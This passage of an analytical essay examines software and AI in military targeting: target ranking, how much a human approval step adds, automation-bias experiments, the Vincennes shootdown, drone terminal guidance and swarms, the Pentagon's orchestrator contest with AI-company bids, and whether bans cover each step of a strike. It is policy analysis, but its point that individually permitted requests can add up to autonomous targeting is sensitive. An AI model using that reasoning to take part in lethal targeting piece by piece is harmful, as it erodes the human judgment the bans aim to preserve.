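Rejecting a candidate only partly solves this. An officer who doubts the barracks can refuse to strike it, but can't choose a better target that is too far down the list to appear. Mistakes at the bottom of the list are also hard to detect. If the software ranks a real missile launcher 400th and nobody reviews it, the launcher won't show up in any count of rejected recommendations. The ranking could be poor even if officers approved 99% of what they saw.

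One fair objection is that commanders have never seen every candidate, since human staff also sort and discard them, for reasons that may be no clearer than a computer's. A written formula could be an improvement, because a commander can read it, argue about it and change the weights. That is much harder when staff ask a language model to rank targets by "importance". The model may give a plausible reason for each target's rank without applying the same weights throughout, and a slightly different request could produce a different order.

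Ranking can also help people find mistakes. The same database that lists targets for strikes could sort them by the age of their evidence, so that staff could recheck old files like Minab's first.

Software can influence a strike without producing a long list of targets. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat told NPR that they were farm laborers on their way home from work, but the US military rejected his claim. A person ordered the strike, but without Maven's detection the commander might never have had to decide whether to attack the vehicle.

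## What the person approving a strike contributes

The ground commander in the Syrian raid could have decided not to attack the vehicle that Maven had detected. In principle, the approval step always gives somebody that choice, and militaries rely on it to answer worries about software in targeting. How much protection the step offers depends on what the person can add to what analysts and software have already done.

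### The approval step

The person who approves a strike is usually a commander, advised by intelligence staff and a lawyer. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, it is a foundational principle of the Israeli military that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) writes that in the US military, the analyst who finds a target is rarely the commander who authorizes the strike. Talbert is an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command.

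A typical file might contain a location, some images, a proposed weapon, an estimate of civilian harm and a legal summary. The commander can check some of this directly. Live video may show people standing near a truck, and anyone can compare the legal summary with the facts in the file. It is much harder to check whether the truck in Tuesday's image is the one in Thursday's, whether a building's record is current, or what the file leaves out, because somebody has to go back to the sources.

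If the commander rejects the strike, staff can gather more evidence, choose another weapon or drop the target, but the truck may drive away in the meantime. The commander's doubt helps the next commander only if somebody records it where that person will look. In Minab, an analyst's correction never reached the target database.

An approver can also reject a strike when the file contains no mistakes. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't attack everything. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that software weakens this restraint by supplying far more lawful targets than people could find. Commanders could then approve each strike correctly and still cause much more destruction. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument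 is theoretical, but it means that counting the errors an approver catches would miss a good approver's decisions to reject lawful strikes.

It isn't clear what standard approvers have to meet. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, Australian targeting doctrine doesn't specify the standard for a soldier whose recommendation came from AI.

### The West Point experiment

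Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers respond to advice about targets. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, completed an online survey with an aircraft identification task. The comparison group was 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022, in an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, this group included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

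Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practiced five times with feedback and then identified ten aircraft, five easier and five harder, with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

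| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| After advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| After advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| When the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| When the adviser was still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

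The cadets were less easily swayed, and they paid attention to whether the adviser had been tested, which the public hardly did. Neither group treated the AI significantly differently from the human analyst. The experiment may therefore measure how readily people take advice from anyone, more than a particular tendency to defer to machines.

The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates of changing answers, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The cadets' rate is a little over half the public's in both sets of figures. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and couldn't mislead anyone. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for a cadet and 18.2% for a member of the public.

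The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues conclude from them that people discount correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice. But their totals, 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public, match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, not just those in which the AI disagreed with the participant. So a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would seem to count as rejecting the advice.

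The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who can do the task has good reason to ignore bad advice. The gap between the groups persisted when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the difference but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets are students, nobody's life depended on their answers, and AI became far more familiar in the three years between the two surveys. The experiment also couldn't test what happens when software fails to raise an alert and the person therefore does nothing, which is roughly what officials describe in the Minab case.

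### Experiments on decisions to kill

Other researchers have asked people to decide whether to shoot, with very different results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two simulations of drone warfare, with 135 and 423 participants. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight images flash by, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot that had warned them it could be wrong then agreed or disagreed at random, and they chose whether to fire a missile.

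When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance, in the second. Participants who kept their answer had been more confident in it from the start.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found almost the opposite. In 2024 they showed 81 Australian officer cadets twelve video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops, and asked them to shoot only if the stranger was clearly hostile. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels that imitated an AI's, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. The researchers had told the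 cadets that labels could be wrong, and a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, was the largest of these experiments. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants got more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and complains that legal scholars often assume it without testing for it.

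That complaint is fair, and this is the best evidence that soldiers don't automatically approve whatever a machine recommends. But comparing software with human officers can't show whether participants approved the right strikes, because they might trust software less than people and still trust both too much.

The experiments may have produced different results because only some participants could check the evidence themselves. The Australian cadets could see whether the stranger held a rifle and largely ignored the labels, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of an image and mostly deferred. The studies also differ in other ways, including who took part, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, approvers should be most likely to defer to software on questions they can't check from their desks, such as whether two images show the same truck.

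None of the experiments resembles reviewing the two-hundredth file of a long shift. *Robots in the moral loop* notes that most earlier work on how machines influence moral decisions used short encounters and either-or dilemmas, whereas a real commander can also wait or ask for another look.

### Iran Air Flight 655

People can also err by rejecting a machine's correct output, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The usual military example is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board that the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down on July 3, 1988. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification.

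The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports a slightly different account. It explains that Aegis couldn't identify aircraft types and left that to people. But Aegis's sensor data were accurate, and showed a plane climbing steadily in a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian transponder code.

Shortly after the airliner took off, an operator picked up a military transponder signal, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the same airport, and matched it to the airliner. Word spread among the crew that an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching. A crew member then reported that the plane was descending, as an attacker might, although the ship's own data showed it climbing through about 12,000 feet. The inquiry suggested that he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected,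 which it called "scenario fulfillment".

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and he relied on what his crew told him. The inquiry concluded that he might not have fired if he had used only the information from the ship's computer system.

In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history command, gives another explanation for the report that the plane was descending. In Cox's account, the captain asked about the plane by a track number that the computer had already reassigned to an American jet, which really was descending. The inquiry had ruled out a mix-up of tracks in the data link between the ships, so the cause remains disputed.

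Either way, "algorithm aversion" describes the case poorly, since nobody seems to have distrusted Aegis. Trust in Aegis aboard a nearby frigate, USS Sides, may even have done harm. According to Cox, its commander correctly judged that the plane was an airliner, but didn't pass on his assessment because he assumed the cruiser had a better picture from its more advanced radar.

A second approval didn't help. The captain asked his superior, an admiral on another ship, to approve the attack. The admiral agreed on condition that the cruiser first warn the aircraft, but he was relying on the cruiser's report that it was an approaching F-14 fighter. He could judge only whether it was right to fire if that report was true.

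### Why better software can hide its last errors

Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier research, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues attribute this mainly to human factors and training. But even a perfectly rational approver would have some reason to object less as software improves.

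Take an invented approver who rejects 60% of wrong nominations and, by mistake, 5% of right ones. Here is what happens with 1,000 nominations.

| Software's accuracy | Wrong nominations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | about 50 | 11% |

The approver is equally skilled in both rows, but with the better software, nearly nine out of ten objections are mistaken. An approver who learns this from experience will object less often, and so will one whose superiors complain about missed targets. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because improvements tend to remove the obvious ones first. They might come from old records and misleading images that would fool a person too.

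Better software still leads to fewer mistaken strikes if nothing else changes. Suppose the approver comes to trust it so much that they reject only 20% of the wrong nominations. Eight of the ten wrong ones then go through, compared with 40 of the 100 before. But a military that trusts its software may also use it to nominate more targets. With 5,000 nominations at 99% accuracy, 50 are wrong, and if the approver rejects 20% of them, 40 go through. That is as many mistaken strikes as before the software improved, and the approver now catches ten errors instead of 60.

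Talbert writes that Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003 believed the system's automated threat classifications over contradictory human observations, and that this contributed to the downing of two friendly aircraft.

### Minutes per target

Approvers also need time. For example, keeping ten approvers on duty around the clock takes at least thirty people on eight-hour shifts and provides 14,400 minutes of working time a day. That allows 14.4 minutes per nomination if there are 1,000 a day, or 2.9 minutes if there are 5,000. If each nomination needed half an hour, 1,000 a day would require 21 approvers on duty at once, and 5,000 would require about 104.

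American forces struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war on Iran, but nobody knows how long anyone spent on each. Staff had reviewed many of those targets beforehand, so the time available wasn't limited to that day. Dividing the day by the number of targets is a better guide to review time once the prepared list runs out and software such as Maven supplies new targets within minutes.

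Review times can also vary widely around the average. Nominations come in bursts, and a sensible commander would spend two minutes on a tank in open desert and an hour on a building in a town. Ten people who spent 20 seconds on each file, as one Israeli officer described doing, could approve 43,200 a day, more than the number of men reportedly on Lavender's list. But Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in The Washington Post, think the early accounts of decisions in seconds were probably wrong.

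In the experiment on detecting undersea threats reported in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tired participants were more confident in their false alarms. An approver tired from a long shift may see no reason to ask for a second look.

### What training, design and time can repair

Training probably helps, though the West Point result is only suggestive. It seems useful to teach officers which kinds of error a particular system makes, and to show them past cases in which it gave a wrong nomination with high confidence. Teaching them to distrust software in general would be a mistake, because they would also reject more of the correct nominations.

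Changes to the screen require fewer resources, and Talbert proposes several. The software could hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. Questioning a target should take no more effort than approving it, because approval becomes the default if it takes one click and an objection takes five. The person authorizing a strike could also be required to write one sentence on why the target meets the criteria now. Talbert accepts that these steps take time, that some would be impractical when a missile is seconds away, and that people under pressure may complete them without thinking.

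Experimental support for such measures is mixed. Holbrook and colleagues mention a study in which prompts to think analytically reduced overreliance on AI, though the task was planning healthy meals. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested people managing simulated uncrewed vehicles. Participants seemed to examine extra information more closely when the software gave no recommendation, but the information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. So simply withholding the recommendation might make approvers work harder without making them more accurate.

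All these repairs help a person weigh the evidence in the file. They help much less if software has already left evidence out, as the police officer left out the alibi video in Davidovic's comparison. Talbert calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which the person sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight.

A hypothetical example shows how much this limits the approver. Suppose that only 30% of the files on wrong targets contain anything that would reveal the mistake. If approvers notice half of those clues, they stop 15% of the wrong strikes. With better training, a better screen and plenty of time, they might notice every clue and stop 30%. To stop more, they would have to ask for material that isn't in the file. A tidy file gives them little reason to ask, and Talbert considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases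 in an operations center.

Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, other possible targets and its own uncertainty, even if this slows the strike. That would help, but software would still select which alternatives to show. People find some errors only by going back to the original material. In a training exercise that Talbert describes, an AI system was monitoring hotel cameras for a particular man. He lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side door, and the software ranked that camera's footage below more confident matches elsewhere. When another sensor suggested that he had left the building, an analyst rewound the footage and recognized him by his uneven walk. The analyst could do this because the footage was still available and the other sensor had given a reason to look again. A commander with 2.9 minutes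 and a finished file would need someone else to have already checked the original material.

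## From an approved order to the weapon's own choices

Even if the commander has the original material checked before approving the strike, how much the commander has decided depends on the order. "Destroy any truck of that type in the valley" leaves far more of the targeting to the drone than "destroy that truck" does.

### What an approval covers

| Approved order | What the officer settled | What the machine settles later |
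|---|---|---|
| Hit the truck I've marked | The individual target | The path and the moment of impact |
| Hit any truck of that model | The kind of target | Which truck, where and when |
| Hit any armed vehicle in this square before 7 a.m. | A description, a place and a deadline | Whether a vehicle counts as armed, which one to hit, and when |

One can compare orders by counting the objects that could satisfy each. The officer has chosen the target if only one object fits the order. When several fit, the drone's software makes the final choice, and the officer may never learn what else it could have hit. The American directive and the UN text make roughly the same distinction, though both also let the officer choose a specific group.

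The number of objects the weapon can choose from can rise after the officer has approved the order. Suppose the order names one truck, and the drone loses sight of it. At 30 kilometers an hour, the truck could be anywhere within one kilometer of its last known position after two minutes, an area of about 3 square kilometers. After ten minutes, it could be anywhere within five kilometers, an area of about 79 square kilometers. If there is one similar truck for every 20 square kilometers, the smaller area contains 0.16 similar trucks on average and the larger one nearly four. After ten minutes, the approval to hit one truck has in practice become permission to pick one of about five, although the order's wording has not changed.

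A drone that keeps the truck in view avoids this problem, but the approval can still go out of date in other ways. If the crew surrenders or a bus stops alongside, the attack may no longer be lawful, even though the drone is still following the right truck.

### Finishing an attack without a radio link

A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by watching its video until impact, but jamming often cuts the link before then. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the video while the link still works. Software on the drone then looks for the same object in each new frame and steers toward it. The pilot chooses the target, but the software has to determine whether the object in the latest frame is still the one the pilot marked, which is harder in smoke or among similar vehicles.

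The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, describes these drones as a response to Russian jamming. It says Russia first used machine vision in the second half of 2023, with the Lancet-3 drone. In mid-2025, it judged that such drones could home in on a target after losing contact but couldn't tell targets apart without a person.

If the pilot marked one truck, terminal guidance doesn't make the drone an autonomous weapon. It is less clear how much the pilot chose when the software detects the target first. In *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a Radio Svoboda report on the Ukrainian forces, Martyshchenko (2026) quotes an admirer of the technology as saying that the AI detects a target from a kilometer away, when the pilot may not see it, and puts a square around it. The pilot can still refuse, but is approving the software's suggestion with a few seconds of flight left.

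Losing the link early can also shift the choice of target from the pilot to the software. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airbases, pilots steered drones remotely toward long-range bombers, and onboard software took over if the signal lagged or failed, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. Its developers had trained it on images of the bombers to recognize where to strike. If a pilot had lined up on one bomber before the link failed, the software only finished the attack. If several were still in view, the software may have picked one. Either way, people had chosen the airbases and the type of aircraft, and a strategic bomber is hard to confuse with anything civilian. Ukraine's security service claims that the drones hit 41 aircraft, while conservative counts put the number destroyed at a dozen or more. Neither figure shows how many hits came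 after the software took over.

### Searching an area

A loitering weapon circles over an area until it attacks or runs out of fuel or battery. The name describes how the weapon flies, not who picks the target. The Lancet and the Harpy are both loitering weapons, but the Lancet relied on people to identify targets, while the Harpy finds enemy radars by itself.

When a weapon searches for targets itself, the officer sets the target description, the area and the time, and the weapon determines the rest. The officer therefore affects how likely a mistake is but does not choose which object might be attacked by mistake.

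Suppose a weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. If it examines a single civilian vehicle, the chance of a wrong match is 0.1%. If it searches a busy district and examines 500, the chance of at least one wrong match is about 39%, assuming that the errors are independent and that no real target ends the search first. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the risk is higher in the second because the officer approved a search instead of a target.

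### Groups of drones and the $100 million prize

An orchestrator is software that turns a commander's plain-language order into tasks for several machines. On January 13, 2026, the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for an orchestrator that could direct drones of different makes in the air, on land and at sea. Ukrainian units use a soldier to fly each drone, but Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) explains that the software is needed because commanders can't spare that many soldiers.

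In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, asked for software that takes "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". He also called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. Another official expected the software to affect the drones' "lethality" directly, so the organizers had more than reconnaissance in mind.

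Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes two sample orders from the guidance for companies. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which software can carry out by calculating five positions. The other tells the drones to hold position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", so someone or something has to decide what counts as a threat and what the drones should do about it. A commander could easily give that order without noticing that it leaves both questions open.

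The contest began with software alone, and its organizers planned to add real vehicles later. Later stages cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and then "launch to termination". "Termination" could mean the attack or just the end of the mission. The organizers planned to finish in about six months, but the contest was still incomplete in November. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays a Pentagon announcement of November 19 that the department had "advanced" the program and would publish the results at the end. Companies that fail a stage drop out, so some of those picked early in the year may no longer be competing.

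A separate American test on January 8 shows how hard it can be to establish who chose a target. One leader drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the group, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. The video would look the same whether the leader drone chose the tanks, which would make the group an autonomous weapon, or a person chose them and the software only organized the attack.

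Auterion says the operator assigns objectives and authorizes lethal effects, but Auterion is the seller. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says in an article carried by MEXC that if one drone is lost, another takes over its target, and that a drone cut off from all communication still tries to hit its own target. Neither feature lets the drones choose new targets.

This arrangement could become harder to maintain as swarms grow. *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes an exercise in which an operator marked individual vehicles on the screen before the drones attacked them independently. Auterion had demonstrated the software with at least 20 drones, and Meier expects it to handle hundreds. If marking a target properly takes ten seconds, marking 300 takes 50 minutes, and the earliest marks are old by the time the operator finishes.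 The operator could approve "any vehicle in that column" much faster, with a single sentence.

### What the AI companies offered to do

Most of what is known about the companies comes from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and from records its reporters saw. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) covers OpenAI's part. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* and UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* carry Bloomberg's later reporting on the other companies.

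| Company | Part in the contest | Limit on its share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI partner in two selected bids | Translating voice commands into digital instructions, with no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting authority |
| Anthropic | Applied, not selected | Translating the commander's intent and coordinating the drones, with no autonomous targeting or weapons decisions |
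| Google | Selected, then withdrew on February 11 | None reported |
| SpaceX and xAI | Selected | None reported |
| Palantir | Selected | None reported |

Google's official reason for withdrawing was a lack of "resourcing", but the records show that it withdrew after an internal ethics review. Its motive was probably ethical, though the records don't prove it. Some of the staff involved were disappointed to leave.

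Anthropic submitted its bid while arguing with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, the company accepted that the work might eventually produce lethal swarms but didn't think developing the technology crossed its red line, because a human could still monitor the system and stop it. Anthropic also proposed joint research with the Pentagon on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely. So the term "fully autonomous" seems to have been as narrow in practice as it looks on paper, and not to have covered a swarm that picks its own targets while a person watches.

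### Whether a translator controls the weapon

Several defense officials wanted a limit much like OpenAI's. According to The Decoder, they told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands and not control how drones behave. Whether those two jobs are separate depends on the command.

If a commander marks a truck and orders drones 2 and 3 to hit it, a language model can put the order into the drones' format without adding anything. But if the order is "clear the ridge of rocket launchers before the convoy arrives", someone or something must first decide where the ridge ends, what counts as a launcher, how many drones to send, and whether they should attack at once or report back. If the language model makes these decisions, it has written the target description and decided what the approval covers. The company could still call this translation, because the model hasn't steered a drone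 or released a weapon.

I think it is useful to compare the order with the instructions the software produces. The software chose any detail about the target, the area or the timing that appears in the instructions but not in the order. A commander could take back those choices by reading and confirming the instructions, but this would take time, which the orchestrator is meant to save.

Coordinating the drones, which Anthropic also offered to do, gives the model more influence than translation does. Scout AI's Fury orchestrator, for example, checks mission plans, assigns a role to each vehicle, monitors progress and adjusts tasks, according to NextGen Defense. Software can do all of this without selecting a target, as long as a person chooses every target and the targets stay fixed. But the software is selecting targets if "adjusting tasks" includes sending a drone to something it has just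 found.

Anthropic's safeguard, a person who can stop the drones, also needs a working link. Under the contest guidance, the orchestrator must work when communications are intermittent, and may eventually have to run without access to the cloud. The display must also prevent "false assumptions of control", which is sensible because an operator might press "stop" when no drone is in range to receive it. OpenAI's Pentagon contract keeps its models in the cloud. If the company applied the same rule to the contest, its translator couldn't reach drones in jammed airspace, but they would still be acting on its last translation, however old it was.

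### What has happened in battle

Drones that complete an attack after losing their link to the operator are in regular use in the war in Ukraine. There is much less evidence of weapons that search for and choose their own targets.

More than a dozen developers, dronemakers, military insiders and analysts told Euromaidan Press that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot, though each ability was available separately (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). One developer for Ukraine's National Guard disagreed slightly, saying that both sides already had the capability but weren't using it widely. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also found that autonomy was partial and that people were still critical to decisions to attack.

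An operation without soldiers can still be under close human control. In 2026 Ukraine announced that it had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Decoder (2026) points out that in a comparable operation in December 2024, people controlled the ground robots remotely.

The main claim of fully autonomous killing concerns a single test. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten drones in a "Terminator" mode had killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts that the drones cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked with no human input. If this is accurate, people chose the part of the front and the moment of launch, but not which people the drones would kill.

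Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology, so he was well placed to know what happened but also had a commercial interest in the story. He is the "official" in Sparkes's headline, *Ukrainian official confirms first battlefield deaths caused by fully autonomous AI drones*, but he is an industry figure, and Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test. He also said the technology was never put into wider use, which probably wouldn't help him sell drones. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, but this is hard to reconcile with accounts of Spiderweb, in which software flew the last part of some attacks.

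Claims about Russia's weapons come largely from Ukraine, its enemy. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range weapons, treats it as established that Russian drones and missiles can lock on to targets and continue without a link. It cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that Russia has drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose their own targets. Ukraine's reports are worth taking seriously because it can examine the wreckage, but finding a capability there doesn't prove that the weapon used it in an attack.

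Better proof may be hard to get because a drone that cuts its link may leave no video or operator's log, as Small Wars Journal notes, and it usually destroys itself on impact. The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it would be for weapons that people fly by video.

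## Applying the bans one step at a time

The drones that reportedly hunted soldiers near Chasiv Yar would be autonomous weapons under any of the usual definitions. The hypothetical strike on one vehicle is harder to classify because it consists of seven requests to software, and an officer approves the strike between the sixth and the seventh.

A provision now before Congress could apply to these requests, in addition to the company terms, the American directive and the UN draft. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on June 10 as part of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. The provision would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It isn't law, and a vote on taking up the bill failed in July (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization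 Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The UN draft isn't binding either, and in November Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

### The seven requests under each text

In this table, "permitted" means only that the text doesn't forbid the request. The seventh request appears twice because its instructions could take two forms.

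| Request | Anthropic, public policy | Anthropic, military terms | OpenAI contract | Directive 3000.09 | UN draft | Senate provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate an intercepted call | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Match the vehicle across two images | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Summarize where it stops each day | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
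| Rank it against forty others | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Unclear |
| Choose among available aircraft | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Draft the legal summary | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Tell a drone to hit the approved vehicle | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Unclear |
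| Tell a drone to search for vehicles of that type | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear | Permitted with senior approval | Permitted with limits | Unclear |

"Forbidden" appears only under Anthropic's public policy, which an army with its own contract may not have to follow. In April, the policy's weapons clause covered making or acquiring weapons. Anthropic now also forbids customers from operating software for the "weapons functionalities of weapons systems, including targeting, fire control, or engagement". A separate clause forbids tracking people or their property without consent, including by analyzing records collected earlier, so it seems to cover the image match and the summary of stops.

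Two of the unclear entries in that column depend on what "targeting" means. Choosing an aircraft and drafting a legal summary are probably allowed if it means aiming a weapon, but both are forbidden if it means the whole process that the Air Force calls targeting. The policy also names "battlefield management", which sounds like choosing aircraft, but only as an example of tracking. The entry for translation is unclear because translating one call may or may not count as tracking the caller.

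Whether Anthropic's military terms ban the search order depends on the word "fully". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", vital to the defense of democracy. A drone that searches a valley while a soldier watches and can stop it might be only partially autonomous. If nobody is watching, the ban seems almost certain to apply.

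OpenAI's contract forbids the model to "assume" high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval. A ranking that shows the officer one vehicle heavily influences the decision, but the officer still makes it, so the model hasn't assumed it. Even the order to hit the approved vehicle is conditional, because the contract requires testing before anyone uses AI in a semi-autonomous system. It is unclear whether the contract bans the search order, because the clause depends on the word "independently" and on some other rule that "requires human control". Both also weaken the clause as a whole. The most relevant rule, Directive 3000.09, may soon change. According to Liang, President Trump told the Pentagon on June 5 to rewrite it. If Howard and Versweyveld are right about the contract, OpenAI's restriction will change with it.

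The current Department of Defense directive lets the software in a semi-autonomous weapon prioritize "selected targets", but nobody has selected any of the forty-one vehicles when the software ranks them. The ranking is probably still allowed, because the directive's list of permitted functions isn't exhaustive and the operator controls the final choice. The UN entries for the first six requests also depend on a person choosing the vehicle, and on there being no automatic link from the ranking to the drone that would make the whole arrangement "capable" of attacking without a person.

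The Senate provision is the only text here under which approving a target without real judgment might be a violation. The directive requires weapons that *allow* people to exercise judgment, whereas the committee wants the Pentagon to ensure that they do. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the bill as barring lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". An officer who clicks "approve" after three seconds has approved the vehicle, but may not have exercised an appropriate level of judgment. This is uncertain because "appropriate" is as vague in the bill as it is in the directive.

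The provision might also cover the ranking. The committee took much of its text from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which applies to any "artificial intelligence capability", not only to weapons. Kelly's bill defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability to exercise "informed human agency", and an officer may not be well informed if the ranking hides the other forty vehicles. But several of the bill's design requirements apply only "when appropriate given system design", so a company could argue that its design makes supervision inappropriate. One expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the Senate provision is a step forward, but may preserve only the appearance of human control without ways of holding people accountable.

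### Can permitted steps add up to a forbidden result?

The table supports a strong argument that the bans fail. Autonomy is a property of the whole system, so no single part needs to have it, just as no single part of a mousetrap catches mice. A supplier could check every request against a ban, approve each one in good faith, and still help build what the ban was meant to prevent.

In the hypothetical strike, software did all six tasks that came before the approval. The officer received a file on one vehicle, and it contained no reason to refuse. If the software had sent the file straight to the drone, the drone would have hit the same vehicle, so the officer's click changed only the legal classification of the strike.

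One option is to forbid only the requests that come closest to choosing a target. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, see an important difference between software that processes intelligence and software that nominates targets. They argue that intelligence software takes over some analysis but doesn't necessarily replace human judgment about whom to kill, while nomination software may let people offload "the morally and legally weighty task of deciding upon targets". They think autonomous weapons may raise this problem less. That is plausible, since a commander who launches a weapon to search an area at least knows that the weapon will make the final choice, while an officer who accepts a recommendation can leave the choice to software without noticing.

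But a ban on nomination alone wouldn't have saved the vehicle in the example. The mistake was in the image match, which was ordinary intelligence work. A human analyst ranking the vehicles afterward would have used the same faulty record. Wood and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that both kinds of software can make exactly the same mistakes.

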